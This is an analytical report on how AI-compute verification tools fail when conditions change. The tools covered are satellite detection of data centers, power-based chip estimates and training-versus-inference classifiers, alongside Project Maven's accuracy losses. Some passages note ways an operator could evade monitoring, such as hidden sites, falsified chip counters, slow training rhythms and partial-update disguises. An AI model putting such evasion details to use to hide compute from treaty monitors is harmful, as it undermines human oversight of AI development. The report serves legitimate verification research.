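Kanyini's pixels are 75 metres across, compared with 10 to 20 metres in the Sentinel-2 images. A fault cut off the satellite's camera in mid-2025, so the team worked on the ground with 40 images that Kanyini had already sent back.

They scored the maps by mean IoU, which averages the overlap for two classes, such as cloud and clear sky:

| Test | Clouds | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 images | about 84% | about 79% |
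| Kanyini images, before retraining | 37% | 82% |
| Kanyini images, after retraining | 90% | 91% |

The new sensor made the cloud maps almost useless but seemed to improve the flood maps, so a change of sensor can evidently raise a model's scores as well as lower them. Most of the errors in the cloud maps were false alarms. The model mistook clear ground for cloud, which raised the false-positive rate from about 2% to 43%. False alarms would be the better kind of failure for a monitor, since analysts would soon notice thousands of absurd detections.

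Du and colleagues blame the losses on Kanyini's coarser resolution and on differences in how the two sensors record the same surface. They suggest that for floods, Kanyini's images may happen to resemble the original training data more closely. They did not test this, and the physics of the two tasks is another possible reason.

Water reflects very little near-infrared light, so it looks dark in that band compared with the green one. A standard water index uses this contrast:

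(green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared).

The index is a ratio, so it does not change if a new sensor records both bands as 20% brighter. A model that has learned something like this ratio would cope well with such a change. A wide flood is also still visible with 75-metre pixels. Clouds are recognisable mainly by their brightness and texture. A different calibration alters the brightness and larger pixels alter the texture, so a model that relies on both can easily mistake bright ground for cloud.

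The Kanyini flood test may also have been easier than the Sentinel-2 one. The team created the correct flood maps for Kanyini by applying the water index and then fixing mistakes by hand, so a model that had learned the same contrast would score well against them.

Comparing models on the same Kanyini images avoids this problem. After the team retrained the last part of the model on labelled Kanyini images, the flood score rose from 82% to 91%. The change of satellite had therefore lowered the flood score by about 9 points and the cloud score by about 53. The loss was much larger for clouds, but flood mapping appears unaffected only when the baseline comes from the old satellite.

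### Project Maven in the jungle and the snow

Project Maven has used object detection in the field in several parts of the world. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven's models find possible targets in satellite or drone images and mark them with yellow boxes for the operator. Most of what the public knows about their accuracy comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote a magazine feature about the system and later a book.

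Maven's first training data came largely from drones over the Middle East, and early results were poor even in dry country. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special forces in Somalia first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped at times, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

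Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that once the models had become good enough in desert conditions, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that success rates dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of jungle instead of dusty ground. Neither account defines "accuracy" or "success rate", so the figures could refer to recall, precision or some mixture of the two. The drop from 70% to 30% is a relative loss of 57%, close to the worst result in the RWDS climate test, but the similarity means little without knowing what was measured.

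In Ukraine in 2022, the models had to find Russian tanks in snow, in a country for which they had little or no training data. According to Manson, they couldn't recognise tanks or tell intact ones from those with their turrets blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the models.

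Scores then began to recover, though Manson doesn't say by how much. Kraus says that by May, about three months after the invasion began, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help. This suggests the system was useful again by then, but it is weak evidence about the detectors, because Maven combines many sources of intelligence and people check its suggestions.

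Another pair of figures often quoted for Maven is about 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts. The Kyiv Independent attributes them to Bloomberg and explains that they refer to identifying tanks, with Maven's result falling to 30% in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* also gives the 60% and 84% figures, and adds that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. The Bloomberg feature appeared at the end of February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quoted its opening. The tests must be older than that, so they are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in late 2026.

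The drop from 60% to 30% is still useful because it compares snow with other conditions for the same kind of object. It suggests that snow alone can halve a detector's success rate. However, the accounts include no figure for human analysts in snow. Snow may have hidden some tanks from everyone, in which case part of the drop is due to poor images rather than unfamiliar ones. The 2024 figures also don't independently confirm the numbers in Manson's book, since both probably draw on the same reporting.

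New data have not always solved the problem. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has since shown its top general a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". One reason is that some models receive video from boats with a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

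### From tanks and land cover to data centers

Snow and cloud should be a smaller problem for a monitor of data centers than for an army tracking tanks, which may be gone the next day. A data center stays in place for years, so the monitor can wait for a clear summer image or, like Çağlar and Temizel, combine images from a whole year. Both methods take time, so they help less if the aim is to detect a site during construction or before a particular training run ends.

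The effect of a new sensor depends on which features the detector uses. A hall 300 metres long spans 1,000 pixels in xView's images, 30 in Sentinel-2's and only 4 in Kanyini's. A fan 2 metres across spans about 7 pixels in xView's images but is smaller than one pixel in the other two. Coarser images would still show a large building, but they would lose much of the detail that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. A detector trained on sharp images would probably do badly on coarse ones, and retraining could not restore the missing detail.

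Losses from a change of place are more likely to carry over to data center detectors. Local materials, land prices and climate affect how buildings look, and climate also affects how a data center gets rid of its heat. The results from France, India and the United States show that models trained on one country's buildings can do very badly on another's.

There is less evidence on large industrial or military sites, and it is more mixed. The coal-plant detector did much worse in its Indian search, but clouds and tile edges may explain this more than the change of place. The missile-site detector had perfect recall in a new region, but that region was also in China, where the sites may follow similar designs.

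A monitor cannot apply any of these percentages directly, because none measures how many data centers a detector misses. The experiments give good reason to expect a detector to lose accuracy in a new country, but the monitor would have to test it on data centers there to learn how much.

Maven's recovery in Ukraine may also be hard to repeat for data centers. Training a single Maven model could take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the war provided many Russian tanks to photograph. A country may have only a few dozen large data centers. Repeated photographs of each one would help a model learn about different light and weather, but would add little about how other data centers look.

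The Americans also knew that Maven was failing, because analysts could see the tanks on the road to Kyiv themselves and check whether the software had marked them. A monitor can likewise check whether a detector marks a country's declared data centers. If the country has declared none, an empty list could mean either that the detector searched well and found nothing or that it has stopped working there.

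## Data-center buildings that differ from the training examples

No published study appears to have trained a data center detector in one country and tested it in another. The risk that such a detector would miss unfamiliar designs is therefore inferred from how much data centers vary and from the experiments with other objects described above.

Joshua Clymer's classifier is still the closest thing to a direct test. Koopmanschap and Barten list the capacities of the four facilities it missed as 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis. They break its results down by size but not by country. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) used a trained model to help sort 194 areas of the country by whether they contain very large ("hyperscale") data centers. But the model used location and power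 data rather than images, and every area was already known to contain a data center.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual at present". It would need many training images, and data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial sites. Clymer's classifier shows that automated detection has moved slightly past the conceptual stage, but nobody yet knows how well it would work abroad.

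### How people track data centers

For now, people do most of the public tracking of AI data centers. Researchers at Epoch AI check satellite images, permits and company statements against one another. In the United States, for example, an air-quality permit usually gives the number and capacity of a site's backup generators, because diesel engines pollute the air.

Images are especially useful for checking companies' announcements. In one of its two case studies, FAS followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August.

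These trackers usually start from known sites. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) presents a tool for community groups that downloads images, taken a year apart, of a site whose coordinates the user enters. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), researchers took addresses from a commercial directory, matched them to building outlines and checked the results by eye. SynMax, a commercial tracking company, reports that it monitors over 95% of the capacity on another firm's project list, but that figure doesn't account for projects missing from the list.

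A monitor looking for undeclared sites has no such starting point. A satellite image from May 2024, five months before Khazna's first announcement, shows the Ajman site as two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, with nothing that identified it as a data center. FAS concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

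### Five visible features

FAS also gives analysts guidelines on which features to look for, based mainly on US hyperscale sites run by leading AI developers, with some foreign examples. It warns that these features vary a lot. Analysts need images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer to identify them, and some details require even finer resolution.

| Feature | Purpose | Appearance from above | Resolution |
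|---|---|---|---|
| Main halls | House the servers | Very large buildings, often with flat, pale roofs | 10 metres shows the building, 50 centimetres its details |
| Cooling towers | Release heat into the air from water-cooled systems | Blocks topped with large round fans | 50 centimetres |
| Chillers | Remove heat from the cooling loop | Rows of boxes, with many small fans if air-cooled | Finer than 30 centimetres to see the small fans |
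| Backup generators | Supply power if the main source fails | Rows of thin rectangles without fans, close to the halls | 50 centimetres |
| Substation | Changes the voltage of grid power and distributes it | Open grey lot with metal frames and transformers | 50 centimetres |

The second FAS case study, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, has all five features. It has three substations, and FAS considers its use of both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers unusual. The site is useful for learning the features, but other data centers may show fewer of them.

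Large main halls probably look much the same from one country to another. FAS illustrates them with a data center in Dubai, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and Alibaba's Zhangbei campus in northern China. But warehouses and factories are also large and flat-roofed, and FAS notes that even the hall at Colossus might not be identifiable without the equipment around it. The guideline that the main hall is the largest building in the area also fails in cities, where a data center may occupy part of an existing building.

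Climate and water supply affect the choice of cooling. Cooling towers generally use less electricity than air-cooled chillers but evaporate water, so an operator in a dry region may prefer chillers. The two systems have fans of very different sizes. Epoch AI measured cooling-tower fans 5.5 metres across at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, such a fan spans 11 pixels, while a chiller fan one metre across spans two. A model that has learned to find large fans might fail at a site with small ones, even in images from the same satellite.

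Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, where they don't appear in satellite images. However, these systems typically need cooling towers outside to release the heat, so some of the evidence remains visible.

Analysts rely most on visible cooling equipment to identify AI data centers, but some designs show no obvious cooling. Amazon's standard data center has no visible fans, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat in the same space.

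Cooling towers are also less distinctive on large buildings than on small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling towers would make even a 10-megawatt AI data center stand out. Such a facility fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Their argument depends on the owner building compactly. They assume 5 kilowatts per square metre, but Khazna planned 100 megawatts on a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or 1 kilowatt per square metre. At that density, a 20-megawatt data center would cover 20,000 square metres, and cooling towers are common on US buildings of that size. The percentages also come from a survey of commercial buildings, so they are weak evidence of how many factories have cooling towers.

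The number of backup generators at a data center depends on how much an interruption would cost the operator. Epoch AI reports that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One plausible reason is that a training run can resume from its last saved state after a power cut, whereas a bank's website has to stay online. If so, a data center used only for training may have few generators or none. Strict local limits on diesel exhaust could have the same effect.

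Operators may put substations indoors to control their temperature in hot, dry countries such as the UAE, or to reduce noise elsewhere. Epoch AI has found that Chinese substations are also often inside rectangular buildings, although cables still come out of them. A model trained on open-air American substations could misclassify one of these as an ordinary shed.

In the Ajman images, a local utility's power station stands north-west of the site in a plain rectangular building with a white roof. The station was there before the data center, and the images alone don't show whether it supplies the data center. FAS warns more generally that a substation beside a data hall may serve other buildings, and that the cables that would show which buildings it serves may be underground.

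**Cleared land.** A monitor could also train a model to look for new construction instead of finished equipment. US data centers are spreading over farmland, shrubland and forest, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*, so a model trained on US sites might learn to associate data centers with a sudden loss of vegetation.

In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 images and a standard vegetation index to test how reliable vegetation loss is as a clue. Construction was detectable at 19 sites, but only 14 showed substantial vegetation loss, so at least 5 of the 19 lacked the clue, even within the United States. A desert like the one around Ajman has little vegetation to lose.

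### Missed sites and lookalikes

Indoor substations, fanless halls and a lack of generators could each cause a detector to miss a data center.

False alarms are likely too, because air-cooled chillers are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Cryptocurrency mines may be the hardest to tell apart from AI data centers, since they are also buildings full of computers that need a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

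*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that cooling may be the feature that best distinguishes data centers from other industrial buildings. If so, a detector will either miss data centers without visible cooling or have to give more weight to features that many factories share, which would lead it to misidentify some factories as data centers.

A simplified example shows how the two errors trade off. Epoch AI's analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation. Suppose each is visible at 90% of data centers in the training country and at 10% of other large buildings, independently of the others. In a second country, most substations are indoors, so an open one is visible at only 30% of data centers. Everything else is the same. A monitor could require all three features or accept any two:

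| Rule | Data centers found in training country | Data centers found in second country | False alarms per 100,000 other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 73% | 24% | 100 |
| Any two features | 97% | 86% | 2,800 |

The strict rule loses two thirds of its recall abroad, while the looser one loses about a tenth but raises 28 times as many false alarms. A trained model doesn't follow an explicit rule, but the weight it gives each feature has a similar effect. A developer who tests only in the home country and wants to save analysts' time may therefore choose the version that loses the most recall abroad.

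In real buildings, these features don't occur independently. A factory with its own substation is more likely than a warehouse to also have large cooling equipment, so the strict rule would probably produce more false alarms than the table shows.

### What Epoch AI's database leaves out

A developer who wanted labelled examples of AI data centers would probably turn to Epoch AI's database. It began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By August 2026 it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia (Epoch AI, *AI Data Centers*), and by the end of November it covered 99.

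Cannaday and colleagues had about that many examples for their missile-site detector. But data centers probably vary more than Chinese missile sites do, and a campus with eight identical halls supplies eight images of one design.

The sample is also heavily American. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have 7 each. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation based on Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 then in the database. It attributes the low number to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building.

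Three Chinese examples are too few to train or test a model properly for China. If a developer set aside 9 of the 86 sites at random for testing, there would be a 71% chance that none of them was Chinese. The model could then get an excellent test score, but the developer would have no evidence of how well it works in China.

The way sites enter the database narrows the sample further. Besides relying mainly on sites that are already public, Epoch AI gives priority to those with the most computing power and, with some exceptions, includes only those that begin operating in 2024 or later. These are sensible rules for tracking the AI industry, but they make for an unrepresentative training set:

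- **Small sites** are mostly absent. The 99 sites average about 159 megawatts of computing equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.
- **Urban and converted buildings** are probably rare, because the largest new sites need more land and power than most cities can offer. Older data centers that an owner has refitted with AI chips may also fall outside the date limit.
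- **Unannounced sites** enter only if someone happens to notice them.

Epoch AI sometimes discovers sites that nobody pointed out to it. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers. These discoveries are still skewed toward familiar designs in familiar places, because the researchers can only add buildings they recognize.

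Epoch AI has tried to make the database less American by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States. This gives a model more foreign examples, but it also confounds size with country. If a model trained on the database did badly on the foreign sites, the developer would have trouble telling whether the sites were too unfamiliar or too small.

### Are large data centers hard to hide?

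Epoch AI argues that large data centers are discoverable because an owner can't easily hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. FAS is more doubtful and warns that even hyperscale data centers may be too generic to identify from images unless the analyst already knows where they are.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. Epoch AI's evidence comes mostly from sites it had already located, and it shows that an analyst who looks closely at a large data center can usually see the cooling. The FAS warning is about the earlier step of picking that building out from thousands of others. That warning is one experienced image analyst's judgement, not a measured result, and Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts is some evidence against it. But that score came from a small sample, and nobody has shown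 that it holds in a country whose data centers look different.

Epoch AI's argument is strongest for very large data centers such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, but a treaty violator may need far less. According to Epoch AI, the leading data centers of mid-2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, which would take roughly 100 megawatts, or one data center the size of the Ajman site. The owner may also be trying to hide the data center. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), using an ordinary industrial building would be an easier way to do this than putting the servers under the sea.

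A successful search can depend on knowing roughly where to look and what the buildings look like. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A monitor looking for an undeclared site abroad may have to search a whole country, with no earlier example of the builders' work for comparison.

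## Unfamiliar chips and errors in estimating computing power

After finding a data center, a monitor must determine whether it exceeds any agreed limit on computing power, but the roof hides the chips. Analysts therefore estimate the site's electrical capacity and multiply it by an assumed amount of computing power per watt. They base that assumption on sites whose chips they know, which are mostly Nvidia's, so their estimates can be wrong for unfamiliar chips, much as a detector can misclassify an unfamiliar building.

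### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts its estimates with the cooling equipment, because the electricity that servers use ends up as heat. It fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and uses them to predict a unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. For one building at Google's Omaha site, the estimate for seven cooling towers with two fans each was 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit.

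The next step is to find IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. Power supplies and lighting also produce heat, so IT power is somewhat lower than cooling capacity. For Google, Epoch AI assumes by default that a whole facility uses at most 1.2 times its IT power, which would put the Omaha building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, although it tuned the cooling model partly on the same reference data it uses to check the model. Unfamiliar equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power, but a smaller error might have gone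 unnoticed.

The last step converts power into chips:

estimated computing power = IT power / k.

Here k is the number of kilowatts needed for each H100-equivalent. It depends on the chip:

k = (power per chip × overhead) / (chip's speed relative to an H100).

The overhead accounts for the other processors, memory and networking equipment around the chips. Speed means peak 8-bit operations per second, taken from data sheets. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but cautions that it is incomplete on its own.

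An H100 alone draws about 0.7 kilowatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* puts the total for 100,000 of them at about 150 megawatts, including servers and networking, so k is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. xAI's original Colossus has the same ratio. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists it with 300 megawatts of power and 200,000 Nvidia chips, all H100s or the closely related H200s.

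If the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips each company owned when the site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. For servers other than Nvidia's, it also uses an overhead factor of 1.74, which it calculated from Nvidia's GB200 system.

### A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents

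Suppose an agreement forbids any site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the monitor finds a data center with 100 megawatts of IT power. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the monitor estimates that the data center has about 67,000 and concludes that it complies.

If the chips actually do twice as much computing per watt, k is 0.75 and the site holds about 133,000 H100-equivalents, so the monitor has missed a violation. With the same error, it would clear every site between 75 and 150 megawatts, even though they would all exceed the limit.

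If the chips do half as much computing per watt, k is 3 and the site holds about 33,000 H100-equivalents. The monitor's conclusion is still right for this site, but it would be wrong for some larger ones. A 200-megawatt data center with these chips would hold about 67,000 H100-equivalents, but the monitor would estimate 133,000 and falsely accuse its owner of cheating. The same would happen at every site between 150 and 300 megawatts.

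The two kinds of error compound any mistake about power. If the monitor also underestimated IT power by a factor of 1.4, the site with the efficient chips would hold nearly 190,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the monitor's estimate.

### How much real chips differ

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important alternative to Nvidia's in China, where Nvidia's most capable AI chips can't legally be sold. In 2025 Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the full system delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 system, which has only 72 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It also uses about four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Nvidia's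 system therefore does a little more than twice as much computing per watt.

Estimates for whole data centers show a similar gap:

| Chips | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent (k) | IT power of a site that reaches 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.5 | 150 MW |
| Recent Nvidia chips, at Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 110 MW |
| Mostly Huawei Ascend 910C, at Horinger | 2.1 | 210 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, planned at Horinger | 3.6 | 365 MW |

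The last three rows are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power divided by its estimates of computing power, so they partly reflect its assumptions about overhead. The CloudMatrix comparison is a useful check on the gap between Nvidia and the 910C, because it doesn't rely on those assumptions.

The 950DT has the highest k although it is the newest Huawei chip in the table. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects 76,000 of them to add only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about half an H100 each. A monitor therefore can't assume a newer chip does more of this kind of computing per watt.

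A monitor that assumed 1.5 kilowatts everywhere would overestimate the computing power of a 910C site by a factor of 1.4 and that of a 950DT site by a factor of about 2.4. This could realistically lead to false accusations against Huawei sites, like the one in the example. The monitor could also realistically miss a site that uses recent Nvidia chips, but the error is smaller because those chips do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt as H100s.

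The larger danger is that the monitor assumes the chips come from the wrong manufacturer. Suppose it derives a figure of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent from known Chinese sites, then applies it to a 150-megawatt site in China that holds smuggled Nvidia chips. It would estimate about 71,000 H100-equivalents when the true figure was about 136,000. Ownership records are a sensible guide to which chips a site uses when a company buys them openly, but a government that hides a data center may also hide its chip purchases.

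For TPUs, the direction of the error is unclear. Epoch AI applies the overhead from Nvidia's GB200 to Google's servers without giving a measured power figure for them. If the real overhead factor were 1.5 instead of 1.74, a site estimated to hold 90,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 104,000. The assumed mix of TPU generations could add further error.

Even a correct k goes out of date, because computing per watt keeps rising. Pilz and colleagues found that it rose by a factor of 1.34 a year in leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, which means it doubled in a little under two and a half years. More recent data from Epoch AI suggest a slightly faster pace. The record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for electrical capacity every ten, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

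A cautious monitor could assume the most efficient chips available and investigate every site above 110 megawatts, or above about 80 to allow for errors in the power estimate. That would catch far more violations, but it would also flag sites that are full of 950DT chips and have less than a quarter of the permitted computing power. Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing a detector's threshold.

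### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia in their November study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The study is a good test of how well the method works on unfamiliar chips.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of the four were already operating. In one image, the fans on some cooling towers had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the fans were moving.

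No image shows what is inside the racks, so Cottier and Bye had to infer which chips were installed. They worked out when each building opened, assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation, and used estimates of Huawei's sales. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

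The central estimate puts Horinger below the hypothetical limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the interval extends well above it. A monitor that assumed 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent would estimate 113,000 from the three buildings' 170 megawatts and report a violation, wrongly if the central estimate is right. If the buildings held recent Nvidia chips instead, they would have about 155,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the top of the interval.

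Epoch AI also accounts for empty racks by multiplying the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If Huawei filled the remaining racks with the same chips, the three buildings would reach about 107,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment for those racks is already in place, so the roofs would look the same. The fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to open in late December 2026, would bring the campus to 104,000 H100-equivalents even with only 76% of racks in use.

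Cottier and Bye checked their result against the total supply of chips. Their result implies that Horinger had used 11% of all the 910C chips sold in time for installation by August, which they consider plausible. This check makes a gross overestimate less likely, but it can't show that the chips are Huawei's. There is little reason to doubt that they are in this case, because Huawei owns the site and its documents describe Ascend-based systems, but an undeclared site would have no such documents.

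A data center's electrical capacity can be a poor guide to its number of chips, as a site planned for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so the order would provide nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the site at roughly one gigawatt, which would suggest 667,000 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kilowatts each. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, the order would need less than 300 megawatts, so DeepSeek may intend to buy more chips later or share the site with other users.

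### Can imagery reveal chips at all?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study AI computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, chip type, chip quantity and power consumption are difficult to determine from images. The two later worked on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose most important sources included company announcements and a public ranking of supercomputers.

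The FAS author, who contributed to Epoch AI's satellite work, accepts that these images can't show indoor hardware but argues that they are still valuable for independently checking visible construction and broadly estimating a site's capacity. Colossus supports both points. FAS reports that estimates from its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300. But at 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that range corresponds to anywhere from 133,000 to 333,000 H100-equivalents.

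Substations gave a closer estimate. One at Colossus was about the same size as another that the local utility had labelled as 150 megawatts, so the author inferred the same capacity. The utility's announcement was consistent with this estimate. Heim and Pilz therefore seem too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large sites with visible equipment.

Their objection is much stronger for chip type and quantity. FAS suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks a hall will have. That could improve an estimate of quantity, but it wouldn't distinguish an Ascend rack from an Nvidia one. Epoch AI's chip counts don't refute the objection either, because they depend on sales and ownership data that didn't come from imagery.

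### What the chips are doing

Some agreements would limit only the training of AI models, so the monitor would also need to know how the chips are being used. DeepSeek reportedly wants its 160,000 chips for inference, or running finished models for users. Researchers have built classifiers that try to tell training from inference and from non-AI computing. The classifiers need readings from the chips, their power cables or the site's electricity supply, so they suit data centers that the monitor can already inspect.

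The classifiers rely on differences in how each type of work runs. During inference, data pass forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's internal numbers and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates those numbers. When many chips train one model together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Researchers record power use and other signals while known programs run, summarise each recording by features such as its average level and regularity, and train a classifier to link those features to the type of work.

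Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the most relevant test of transfer between chips. They collected 1,404 recordings from nine Nvidia chip models, using built-in counters that report power, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the chip once a second. Overall, their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a machine-learning model 98.2% of the time, even though many of the training programs were disguised.

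To test transfer, they trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth:

| Training chips | Test chip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Nvidia models | The ninth Nvidia model | 99.8% to 100% |
| One data-center model | Another data-center model | Over 90% |
| One consumer model | A data-center model | Often under 50% |

The paper's text gives 99.4% instead of 99.8% for the worst result in the first row, but transfer was excellent either way. The test is narrower than it may seem because many of the same programs ran on several chips, so the classifier had probably seen much of the test work before on other hardware. This may be why it scored higher on most chips in this test than when it trained and tested on different work from a single chip. The last row shows that transfer can fail badly even between chips from the same company.

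Network traffic could also reveal training, because chips that train together must exchange results at regular intervals. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, and they credit this partly to traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. But none of the nine counters they describe measures NVLink, so any evidence of that traffic must have been indirect. They did not test how well a classifier based on network traffic alone would transfer to other chips.

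An operator who controls the chips could falsify their built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this risk by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on AI models absent from its training data. They say it remains to be shown whether the method generalises to other hardware.

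The clearest sign of training in the researchers' recordings was a brief dip in power during the update, when the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for memory. A chip with a different balance of memory speed and computing speed could produce a longer, shorter or shallower dip, so the classifier's results on one chip may not hold on another. Training that updates only a small part of a model, interspersed with inference, was already the hardest disguise to detect on the H200. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time without having been trained on it, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip.

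A meter on the electricity supply of a whole data center would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second in the paper's model. Delays and temperature changes make the rhythm drift, so the method tracks it instead of looking for one fixed frequency. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

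Those results come entirely from simulated data, in which the main job accounted for 90% of the peak power. A small training run hidden in a large inference site would be harder to find. The search also covered only rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. If unfamiliar chips took five seconds per training step, the main rhythm would be 0.2 cycles per second, below that range, although some of its overtones would fall within it. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar cycle would cause false alarms.

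No published study appears to have trained a workload classifier on Nvidia chips and tested it on TPUs or Ascends. *Minos* (2026) recorded distinct power patterns for AI inference and a scientific program on an AMD chip, so useful signals exist on non-Nvidia hardware. But *An Empirical-cum-Statistical Approach to Power-Performance Characterization of Concurrent GPU Kernels* (2020) grouped programs by their power behaviour on three older Nvidia chips and found that the groups changed significantly from chip to chip. Those were general computing programs, so this is only weak evidence about AI training.

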